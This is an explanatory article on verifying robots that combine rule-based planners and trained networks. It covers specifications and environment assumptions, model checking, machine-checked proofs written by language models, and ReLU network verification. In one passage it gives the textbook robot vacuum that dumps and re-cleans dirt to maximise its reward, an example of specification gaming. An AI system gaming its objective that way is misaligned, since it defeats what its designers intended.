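# Verifying reasoning and learning components with logic, game theory and statistics

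## What it means to verify a system that reasons and learns

Verification means showing, by proof or by evidence with a stated confidence, that a system meets its specification, a requirement written precisely enough for a machine to check. Chip designers routinely verify circuits, and programmers use the same methods to find bugs and security holes (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One well-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Its developers checked it mathematically against a specification that rules out crashes and unsafe operations.

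Robots, driverless cars and drones are harder to verify. They are embodied systems, meaning they sense the physical world and act in it, and most combine a reasoning component with a learned one. A reasoning component, such as a route planner, derives decisions from explicit beliefs, goals or rules. A learned component, now usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from data. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network follows, so engineers have no program text to read and check in the usual way.

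### Verification and validation

Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification is also the right system to build. Teaching slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, express the difference between verification and validation as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The US standards agency NIST gives an example of each in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). A software provider verifies an AI system by checking it against the client's specifications. An organisation that buys the system validates it by checking that it meets the organisation's own needs. Unlike verification, validation therefore requires knowledge of the user and the setting.

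Fields differ in what they call "verification". Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, reserve the word for proof that a system is safe under all disturbances, and they class a failure probability below some threshold as validation. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses "validation" for the whole range of methods. The broader sense of verification defined above includes both the proof and the probability, provided that the probability comes with a stated confidence.

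Seshia and colleagues describe a verification tool that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. It answers yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run of the system that violates the property. The environment model is easy to overlook. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) makes assumptions about the environment explicit by extending the traditional formula M ⊨ P, "model M satisfies property P", to E, M ⊨ P, where E is the environment.

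*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) says that every verification theorem about an agent has this form: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. *AI Magazine* had printed the article in 2015, and it was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures.

### The crossing robot

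An invented example shows what φ and ψ look like in practice. A delivery robot drives at 2 m/s towards a pedestrian crossing and must stop if a person is on it. Every 0.1 s the robot makes a new decision, in three steps:

- A camera network turns the latest image into a report of "person" or "clear".
- A rule-based planner reads the report and applies rules such as "if there is a person on the crossing ahead, stop".
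- A brake controller turns the order to stop into a deceleration of 1 m/s².

The camera network is a learned component because engineers trained it on labelled street images. The planner is a reasoning component. The simplest brake controller is a fixed formula from an engineering textbook, so it is neither, although a manufacturer could train a small neural network to do the same job. The parts form a closed loop because braking changes the robot's position, which changes the next image and therefore the next decision.

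Braking at 1 m/s² from 2 m/s, the robot stops in v²/2a = 4/2 = 2 m. If a person steps out just after the camera captures an image, up to 0.1 s passes before the next decision, and the robot travels up to another 0.2 m. Ignoring computing time, it therefore needs up to 2.2 m to stop.

A reasonable ψ is "the robot never enters the crossing while a person is on it". To prove this, an engineer has to assume that the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² on the actual road surface, that the camera network reports every person on the crossing at the next decision, and that nobody steps onto the crossing when the robot is closer than 2.2 m. These three conditions make up φ, and given them the proof of ψ takes a few lines of arithmetic. The hard part is showing that φ holds, especially the condition about the camera network.

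### Two ways for a verified system to fail

Russell and colleagues point out that a verified agent can still behave badly if the assumption φ about its environment is false in the real world, or if ψ was the wrong requirement.

Suppose wet leaves halve the robot's braking to 0.5 m/s². It starts braking 2 m from the crossing, as the proof allows, and reaches the line at √(4 − 2 × 0.5 × 2) ≈ 1.4 m/s with a person in front of it. The proof of "if φ then ψ" is still correct, but because φ is now false, nothing about the robot follows from it.

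Something similar happened, less dangerously, with CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in it, none of which were in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified last stage, which expands and prints the processor instructions. The paper's main recommendation is to check CompCert's description of the processor's instructions against real processors, which amounts to testing φ. The proof was still worth having, because CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

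An assumption can also start out true and later become false. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, note in a draft technical specification that developers have tested driverless cars on roads where nearly all the other drivers are human. The more successful driverless cars become, the fewer human drivers they will share the road with, so those test conditions will no longer hold.

The standard example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner, which Russell and colleagues take from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its designers ask it to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can also empty its container, its best plan is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. The crossing robot's ψ is also flawed. A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies it, and so does one that hits a child standing a step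 short of the crossing.

Experts make such errors too, even in code that has already been verified. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined a verified library from Amazon Web Services and found non-trivial bugs in the specifications. In one case, the verifiers had replaced a piece of code with a simplified version to keep the proof manageable, and a fault in that version hid an error in the specification. Another bug report led to a large audit of the library and related code. Some specification bugs had survived for years.

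The two failures can also combine. If someone leaves a shop mannequin on the crossing, the camera network reports a person, and the robot obeys ψ by waiting in the path of an ambulance for as long as the mannequin is there. If φ had included the condition that whoever is on the crossing soon leaves, ψ would have been harmless whenever φ held. Russell and colleagues describe the general case, in which a system causes harm by satisfying ψ while φ is violated.

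No proof can show that ψ matches what people want. A proof can only relate formal statements, and nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare ψ with. Validation therefore always involves human judgement at some point.

### Three forms of guarantee

Logic, game theory and statistics each give a guarantee of a different shape. The logical one covers every input:

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y$$

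The claim is that for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y. For the brake controller, X could contain every combination of a speed up to 2 m/s and a distance up to 2.2 m at which the planner orders a stop, and Y could contain every deceleration of at least 1 m/s². X has infinitely many members, so testing cannot check them all, but a proof can cover the whole set at once. A single exception refutes the claim. The claim does not cover inputs outside X, such as a speed of 2.5 m/s downhill.

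Game theory replaces the fixed set of inputs with an opponent who responds:

$$V = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{\tau}\; u(\pi, \tau)$$

Here π is a strategy for the system, τ is a strategy for the opponent, and u(π, τ) is the system's outcome under these strategies. V is the best outcome the system can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Let the outcome be 1 if the robot completes its delivery without ever entering an occupied crossing, and 0 otherwise. If the pedestrian may stand on the crossing forever, V is 0, because the robot either waits forever or breaks the rule. If every pedestrian leaves within a minute, and nobody steps out in front of the robot when it is less than 2.2 m away, the robot can guarantee an outcome of 1. The opponent's allowed moves are therefore part of φ, and engineers can get almost any answer by changing them.

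The statistical guarantee allows some failures and bounds how often they happen:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{D}\,[\,p \le \varepsilon\,] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here p is the true failure rate, and D is the random sample of test cases from which engineers calculate the bound ε. With confidence 1−δ, the failure rate is at most ε. This means that if the engineers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, the bound they calculated would be false in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. With ε = 0.001, a fleet that meets 1,000 occupied crossings a day could drive into one of them every day, on average, and stay within the bound. The bound also does not help anyone predict which crossing it will be. Roy and colleagues criticise most guarantees for learning systems on these grounds, because they describe aggregate behaviour and do not cover any particular decision. The assumption φ here is that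 future crossings resemble the sampled ones. If the robot moves to a city with different clothes, weather or street lighting, the new data differ from the sampled data, which is called a distribution shift, and the bound no longer applies.

### The difficulty as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark saw it in 2015

Programmers verify ordinary software against a fixed machine that they know completely, whereas robots work in environments that are "at best partially known by the system designer". Russell and colleagues considered this perhaps the most salient difference between verifying traditional software and verifying AI. They suggested that engineers might avoid modelling the world by proving only that a system acts correctly given the information it has. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) repeats the suggestion but adds that this approach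 relies much more heavily on the specification being valid.

Designers who cannot describe the world in advance also tend to use learning, about which the 2015 article was more pessimistic. Learning theory supplied bounds with an ε and a δ, but mostly for settings that the article calls "somewhat unrealistic". In one, a system learns from labelled examples drawn independently from a single unchanging distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption). In another, a single, simple agent learns by trial and error and can observe the full state of its world. Even in these settings, a meaningful guarantee needed "prohibitively large sample sizes".

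This was a judgement on the methods of 2015, and later evidence can overturn it. The complaint about i.i.d. data has held up so far. Roy and colleagues wrote six years later that the assumption is "fundamentally untrue of the physical world", and the crossing robot is an example. Its images taken 0.1 s apart are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one street carry far less information than a thousand independent samples. Because the loop is closed, the images also change if engineers retune the robot to brake earlier, and the old recordings no longer represent what the camera network will receive.

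The partly known world also remains a problem. Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could even list the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. Hardware verification usually deals with an uncertain environment by allowing it to do more than it really can, but they expected this to produce so many false alarms on the road that the results would be useless. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same obstacles from a recent research meeting and adds that ψ is hard to state. "Do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and neural activations are precise enough but carry no meaning in which to express the requirement.

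One response is to write ψ for the whole machine. Seshia and colleagues could not say what the specification of a network that recognises pedestrians should be, but "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write down and does not refer to the network. They also proposed that a system should monitor its own assumptions while it runs. The crossing robot could measure its deceleration at every stop and, if it found only 0.5 m/s², limit its speed to 1.4 m/s so that it could again stop within 2.2 m. This works for the brakes, but it is much less clear how the robot could monitor the assumption that its camera network misses nobody, unless it has another way to detect people.

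Size is another obstacle. NIST states that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that many tools accept only fairly small, simple layered networks. They also find that the best robot controllers increasingly use transformers (the design behind large language models) and diffusion models, which produce an action by repeatedly refining random noise.

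Designers can get round this by keeping the part they need to verify small. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides a robot's control system into a large model that handles the task and a separate safety component that works from a few simple sensor readings. Engineers can express requirements such as avoiding collisions in terms of those readings, then verify the small component with existing tools, without having to verify the large model. The divided system still managed varied tasks in three simulated settings, and its developers moved one of the learned controllers onto a physical robot. Russell and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, building agents from separately verified modules. The proof depends on the sensors, because φ does not cover obstacles that they fail to register.

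### Kinds of evidence

Engineers also collect evidence other than proofs and bounds. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a counterexample, and from run-time monitoring, which checks a system during operation. Both give weaker guarantees than verification but can handle larger systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers methods that need only a simulator and no access to the system's inner workings. These methods search for any failure, search for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. The ISO/IEC draft treats formal methods, simulation and statistical evaluation as complements to ordinary testing.

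| Evidence | What a result establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | ψ holds for every input or run of the model | The model and φ match the world |
| Game-theoretic bound | The system can secure a stated outcome against every allowed opponent | The opponent has no moves outside the list |
| Search for failures | A counterexample shows that the simulated system can fail; an empty search proves nothing | The simulator is realistic |
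| Statistical bound | The failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1−δ | Conditions in use match the sample |
| Trials and operating records | The physical machine did or did not fail where people ran it | Later conditions are similar |
| Run-time monitoring | A violation, or the approach of one, triggers a warning or a safe fallback | The warning comes early enough to act on, which for the crossing robot means 2.2 m from the line |

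## Proofs about programs that reason and decide

The planner is the easiest part of the crossing robot to verify, because an engineer wrote down its rules. The usual method is model checking, in which an algorithm searches every behaviour of a model of the system for one that violates the specification.

### Model checking the crossing robot's planner

A model checker works with states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything in the model that can change, and a transition is one step from a state to the next. Suppose the planner stores two beliefs, which are just true-or-false entries in its memory: whether the crossing is occupied and whether the delivery is late. Every 0.1 s it updates both from the latest reports and applies the first of these rules that fits:

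1. If the crossing is occupied, stop.
2. If the delivery is late, drive.
3. Otherwise, repeat the previous command.

The engineer states the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time:

$$\Box\,(B\,\text{occupied} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{drive})$$

The box □ means "always", B means "the robot believes", and ¬ means "not". The formula means that whenever the robot believes the crossing is occupied, its planner does not give the command "drive". The property covers only the command, so the robot may still be rolling to a halt while it holds.

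The search begins in the robot's starting state, say driving on time towards a clear crossing. The next reports can arrive in four combinations, so the checker computes four successor states. It then computes the successors of those, and carries on until it meets only states that it has already seen. Two beliefs and a command allow eight combinations, but the search reaches only five:

| State | Crossing | Delivery | Command |
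|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | clear | on time | drive |
| 2 | clear | late | drive |
| 3 | occupied | on time | stop |
| 4 | occupied | late | stop |
| 5 | clear | on time | stop |

States 3 and 4 are the only ones in which the robot believes the crossing is occupied, and the command in both is "stop". The property therefore holds in every run of the planner, however long, although the checker examined only five states and the 20 transitions between them.

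Suppose a programmer puts rule 2 above rule 1. If the camera network reports a person while the delivery is late, the planner drives with "occupied" in its memory. The checker stops at that state and prints the run that led there, called a counterexample. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, uses a similar two-rule program to introduce the method (Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*). She reports that wrong priorities when several things happen at once are typical of the errors her group finds.

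A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies the first requirement too. A second one, using the symbol ◇ for "eventually", rules that out:

$$\Box\,(B\,\text{clear} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{drive})$$

The planner fails this one. After a person crosses and leaves, it is in state 5, and rule 3 repeats "stop" as long as the delivery stays on time. The counterexample is a loop from state 5 back to itself, in which the robot waits at an empty crossing forever. Changing rule 3 to "otherwise, drive" fixes the fault. It is hard to spot by reading the three rules, and testers would probably stop waiting before they noticed it.

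### When the belief is false

Suppose a person in a grey coat is on the crossing and the camera network outputs "clear". The planner is in state 1, so the robot drives on and hits the person. The proof is still correct, because the planner never stored the belief "occupied" and so did not violate the first requirement.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) deliberately chose this kind of property in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They replace the conventional safety requirement □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, "the program always believes that nothing bad is happening". In their view, the crucial thing to establish is that the program never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Such programs often take over from a human pilot or operator, who also has to decide on the information available, so a regulator may well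 want to know whether the program would decide as the human would. The guarantee covers the system's decisions but not their effects on the world.

This approach works out in detail the suggestion by Russell and colleagues that engineers prove only that a system acts correctly given the information it has. Its main advantage is that nobody has to model streets, weather or pedestrians. Assumptions about those things tend to get buried in a large model, where, as Dennis and Fisher's group warn, users and even the modellers may not notice them.

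To conclude anything about real people, an engineer has to add an assumption about the camera. Ignoring the delay of up to 0.1 s, the argument is:

$$\Box(\text{person} \rightarrow B\,\text{occupied}),\quad \Box(B\,\text{occupied} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{drive}) \;\;\vdash\;\; \Box(\text{person} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{drive})$$

The sign ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. Model checking established the second premise. The first premise is the part of φ that concerns the camera network, and work on the planner cannot make it more likely to be true. However, the method puts this assumption on its own line, where a reader can see it.

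### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Real decision programs have many more rules than the crossing robot's. Dennis and Fisher's group write theirs in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. Beliefs are the program's possibly incomplete or wrong information about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A list of plans sets out what to do for given beliefs and goals. Other components, such as image classifiers and motion controllers, send the program short facts ("battery low", "obstacle ahead") and carry out its commands. The group applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites in low orbit and cruise control.

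The main alternative was the hybrid automaton, a single model of both the discrete decisions and the equations of motion. Dennis and colleagues argue that such models become unwieldy as the decisions get more complicated. Separating the decision program from the equations of motion leaves the checker with a finite set of choices to explore.

The group's tool, AJPF, checks the decision program itself rather than a hand-made model that might differ from the code. It runs the program in a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. The strictest version of the method assumes nothing about the order in which facts arrive, so at every step AJPF gives the program every combination of incoming facts, called percepts, including combinations that make little physical sense.

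Checking every possibility can take a lot of computation. The cruise-control program has four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations at each step and over a million (16⁵) possible sequences after five steps. With ten percepts, the number of sequences passes a million after two steps. A checker avoids much of this work by skipping states it has already visited, but every additional yes-or-no belief can double the number of distinct states, a problem engineers call state-space explosion.

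Dennis gives figures for proving one property of the cruise control: once the car has believed it is safe, from then on it must always eventually believe it is safe or believe it is braking. With percepts arriving in any combination, AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to prove this. It covered only about two and a half states per second because each state involves running a real program.

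The researchers then assumed that a driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. If these rules apply to each step separately, they reduce the 16 combinations to 10. With these assumptions, the proof needed 1,677 states and took 8 minutes 22 seconds, about a quarter of the previous time.

The saving requires a larger φ, and the group showed that this can hide a fault. They removed the software's ability to override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The altered program violated the property when percepts could arrive in any combination, but it still passed the faster check, which assumes that drivers accelerate only when it is safe.

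They addressed this by generating both the restricted environment for the proof and a monitor from one formal description of the assumption. The monitor compares real events with the description while the car drives. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, it detected that the assumption was broken and raised a warning. How the car should then respond is a separate design question. It could hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode, for example.

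### Joining proofs about several parts

A decision program is only one part of a machine, and some requirements concern several parts at once. Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover that must drive to its charger whenever its battery runs low. The proof is a chain:

- If the plan-execution program believes the battery is low and the rover is not already heading for the charger, it sends a recharge message.
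- If the goal-setting program believes a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the target.
- Every route that the route planner suggests includes the target.
- If the plan-execution program believes the target is the charger and has a route there, it tells the control system to follow the route.

The two decision programs are BDI agents, which AJPF is designed to verify. The route planner is an ordinary algorithm, so the researchers modelled it in a different formal language, Event-B. The chain begins with a belief that the battery is low. If the battery gauge is faulty, the rover can run out of charge in the field while all four statements remain true.

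In a vehicle platoon, cars automatically follow one another behind a human driver. The group used AJPF to check the real program and proved that a car never starts to join a platoon unless it believes the leader has agreed. On a motorway it also matters how long joining takes, but AJPF's language cannot express time in seconds. The group therefore proved the timing only for a simplified model of each car, using Uppaal, a model checker that handles time. This model leaves out some awkward cases, such as a car receiving an agreement it never requested.

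### A drone mission checked on every map in a family

BDI verification does not model the physical layout of the world. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues include the layout and let it vary. They take a fixed set of rules for flying a drone from one place to another and search for any map, within stated limits, on which the rules fail.

The drone moves on a three-dimensional grid, at most one cell along each axis per step, and each move uses some battery. Normally it takes the step that brings it closer to its destination. If an obstacle is in the way it climbs, and if a no-fly zone is in the way it moves sideways. The mission succeeds if the drone lands at its destination within K steps without entering an obstacle or a no-fly zone, flying too high or running out of battery. The researchers put a single question to Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of logical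 and arithmetical constraints has a solution:

$$\exists\,\theta,\; \exists\, X_0,\dots,X_K:\;\; \text{Run}(X_0,\dots,X_K,\theta)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\Phi(X_0,\dots,X_K,\theta)$$

Here θ is a map, the X's are the drone's successive states, "Run" means that the drone follows its rules on that map, and Φ is the mission requirement. A solution is a counterexample, consisting of a map and a flight path on it that breaks the requirement. If no solution exists, the rules are correct for K steps on every map in the family.

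The solver treats obstacle positions as unknowns, as in algebra, instead of trying maps one by one. This matters because the families of maps are huge. In the published ranges for maps with obstacles away from the drone's usual route, two obstacles and two no-fly zones can have about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations of position and size.

On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, the solver answered 3,643 queries about families of this kind and found no violation. The slowest took 9.6 seconds. It also answered 3,526 queries about families with obstacles near the route and found a violation in every one. In one, it took 0.41 seconds to place a no-fly zone across the start of the route, where the drone would enter it by following its rules. Larger grids slow the solver down. In the four hours allowed for each grid, it completed 39,050 of the obstacle-free-route queries on a grid with sides of 25 cells, about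 ten times as many as on the grid with sides of 100.

These results are less impressive than the counts make them seem. In the successful case that the paper describes in detail, every obstacle and no-fly zone begins at y = 38 or beyond, and the drone never flies past y = 28, so anyone could get the same answer by looking at the map. The failures are more informative because each gives the designers a specific map to study. But a single bad map makes a query fail, so we can't tell from the 3,526 failures whether the rules fail on most maps near the route or on very few.

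The model is also much simpler than a real flight. Obstacles stand still, the model leaves out speed, and Ain and colleagues check safety only at the grid points, not along the path between them. The drone's rules also take the true map as input, which in effect assumes perfect perception. The proof establishes more about the modelled world than a BDI proof does, and this requires a larger φ.

### Language models as planners

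In the systems described so far, an engineer can read the rules. Robot designers can now also use a language model, a neural network trained on text, to turn an instruction such as "take this parcel to number 12" into a plan. Such a model has no list of rules and no memory entry labelled "occupied".

A verifier can still check the plan a language model produces. Suppose the language model writes: "Drive to the crossing. Look for people. If it is clear, cross. Drive to number 12." A translator turns these sentences into states and transitions, and a model checker checks them against □(B occupied → ¬drive). The check fails at once because the robot looks for people only before it starts to cross. If someone steps out a moment later, the robot believes the crossing is occupied and keeps driving. The designer can send this counterexample back to the language model and ask for a better plan.

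A successful check covers only that plan, whereas one check of the rule-based planner covered every future decision. The same instruction may produce a different plan next time, so the robot has to check each new plan before it moves.

Translation is the other weak point, because both the plan and the requirement start as ordinary sentences. Take "do not drive until the crossing is clear". A literal translation uses the temporal operator U, "until":

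$$\neg\,\text{drive}\;\,U\;\,\text{clear}$$

This formula forbids driving only until the crossing is first clear, so it allows the robot to drive into a second person who steps out after that. It also requires that the crossing eventually become clear, which the robot cannot bring about. A model checker would correctly determine whether each plan satisfies the formula, but its results would not show that the formula is wrong.

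Language models can also translate written requirements into properties for a verifier to check software against. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with the verifier ESBMC to do this. They evaluated the combination on nine systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin that link software to physical equipment. This saves an engineer from writing formulas by hand, but someone still has to compare each property with the original requirement, because the verifier takes the property as given.

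Checking the language model itself the way Dennis and Fisher's group check a decision program is much harder. Their method starts by listing the possible combinations of percepts. The crossing robot's planner has four, whereas there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words or word-pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. The properties they check also refer to beliefs that the program stores explicitly. A language model may write "the crossing is occupied" before it chooses an action, but no rule ties the action to that sentence, and a proof would need such a rule.

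Designers can recover some of this by limiting what the language model decides. Suppose it only proposes driving or waiting, and rule 2 of the crossing robot's planner becomes "if the language model proposes driving, drive". The five states in the table stay the same, with "proposes driving" in place of "late". The model checker already tried every sequence of values for "late", so the proof that the robot never drives when it believes the crossing is occupied still holds, whatever the language model proposes. A guard that overrides a learned controller while the machine runs is often called a shield. The proof does not show that the proposals are good, and if the same language model also interprets the camera images, the robot may again act on false beliefs.

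### Machine-written proofs about ordinary software

Language models have helped verification far more by writing proofs. A model checker searches through a program's states, which works when their number is manageable. For larger programs, verifiers usually write a mathematical proof and have a proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, check every step. Until recently, people had to do most of the writing. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, and the seL4 kernel about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

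Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that writing proofs suits language models despite their mistakes, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts have examined closely, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to pass. A robot's plan has no comparable safeguard, since no small program can decide whether a street is clear.

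In May 2026, the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. In October, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs covering the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). The work took a few weeks, with Anthropic's model Claude writing the proofs and Rocq checking them. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

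The specifications came from existing tests. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, where the input goes in. The researchers turned "this entry point has not crashed so far" into "this entry point does not crash on any input under 64 MB", and Claude proved the stronger statement for 239 entry points. Testing could not have established this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in the widely used library libexpat.

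EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee. It covers only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers build into their code) at the chosen entry points, so the libraries may have other bugs. It applies to programs with a single thread of execution and a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and of the RISC-V processor design. Attempts to prove some targets failed, and Anthropic published their specifications as open problems. A library can also meet the guarantee and still give wrong answers, but the project included at least one stronger proof, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression library zlib conforms to its published standard.

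A week later, the security company Zellic announced a machine-checked proof covering everything a Linux program does on an x86 processor, including the standard library code built into the program (Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. Human experts guided the language models in that project. Proving properties of the compiled program removes the compiler from φ, because any compiler bug would appear in the code that the proof covers.

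When proofs take this little effort, the specification becomes the harder part. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have a language model formalise a software kit, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because the checked proof concerns only the formal model and the specification, and the language model had produced both. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in specifications being difficult, but the bugs that *Verifying Verified Code* found in expert-written specifications support their view. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally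 verified", since people use the phrase for very different things.

All these proofs depend on an exact definition of what a program does. A processor manual defines what each instruction does to each register, so "does not crash" has a precise meaning. The crossing robot's camera network also runs on a processor, so a language model could in principle prove that the network's code never crashes on any image. Even with that proof, the network could still miss the person in the grey coat, because no manual defines which arrangements of pixels show a person.

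## Proofs about a trained neural network on its own

A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers into another, and a verifier can prove statements about that formula. An engineer's query specifies the inputs X, the network f and the acceptable outputs Y. The verifier then tries to prove the guarantee ∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y, which means that every input in X produces an output in Y.

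Suppose the crossing robot's brake controller is a small trained network that should brake at 1 m/s² or more for every speed and distance in X. The verifier may report that this property holds, or it may find a counterexample, such as a speed of 1.4 m/s and a distance of 0.9 m at which the network brakes at only 0.8 m/s². It may also run out of time before determining whether the property holds.

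*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) calls a verifier sound if it confirms a property only when the property holds, and complete if it confirms every property that holds. People want both qualities in a verifier. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound.

### Why each unit splits the problem in two

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

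$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU takes a sum z and outputs z if z ≥ 0 and 0 if z ≤ 0. If an engineer knew which case applied to each unit, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and standard methods would answer the query quickly. Otherwise, each unit leaves two cases to check.

A network with two units is enough to show the effect. Let x be any number in [−1, 1], let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

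and let the property be y ≤ 1. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each unit separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2. This is true but too weak to prove the property. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, and interval arithmetic loses this connection between them.

Splitting the input range [−1, 1] at x = 0 proves that y ≤ 1. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input.

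One split was enough here because the sign of x determines which side of zero each unit's sum is on. In general, n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can skip the split for any unit whose sum stays on one side of zero throughout X, but many units remain undecided in a hard query.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns 3-SAT problems into networks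 with one ReLU per clause and two per variable.

In one construction, each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if a and c are false and b is true, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other true-or-false assignment. For each variable x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so a positive value means that the input is neither true nor false. An input that makes all these quantities zero is a solution of the 3-SAT problem. All known algorithms for 3-SAT take exponential time on the hardest cases, so verifiers do too. Typical cases can be much easier. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's queries, which have up to 100 variables.

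### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made the first large advance on this problem. Earlier solvers struggled because the either-or choices multiplied so quickly, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. Reluplex postpones those choices. It extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for solving linear constraints, and gives each ReLU two variables: b for the sum that goes in and f for the output. The two should satisfy f = max(0, b), but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes how the algorithm lets them disagree for a while:

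1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the links between b and f.
2. If every pair happens to fit, the values are a counterexample.
3. If a pair does not fit, change b or f to repair it, then restore the linear constraints.
4. If repairs to the same pair keep failing, split that unit into its two cases.

In the two-unit network, Reluplex would look for an input with y > 1. Step 1 might give x = 0 and f = 1.5 for the first unit, but ReLU(0) = 0. Raising the unit's input b to 1.5 pushes x outside [−1, 1]. Lowering f to 0 requires the second unit to supply more than 1, which also pushes x outside that range. After a split at x = 0, neither case has a solution, so no counterexample exists. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex is sound and complete, and can often disregard many of the ReLUs without splitting them.

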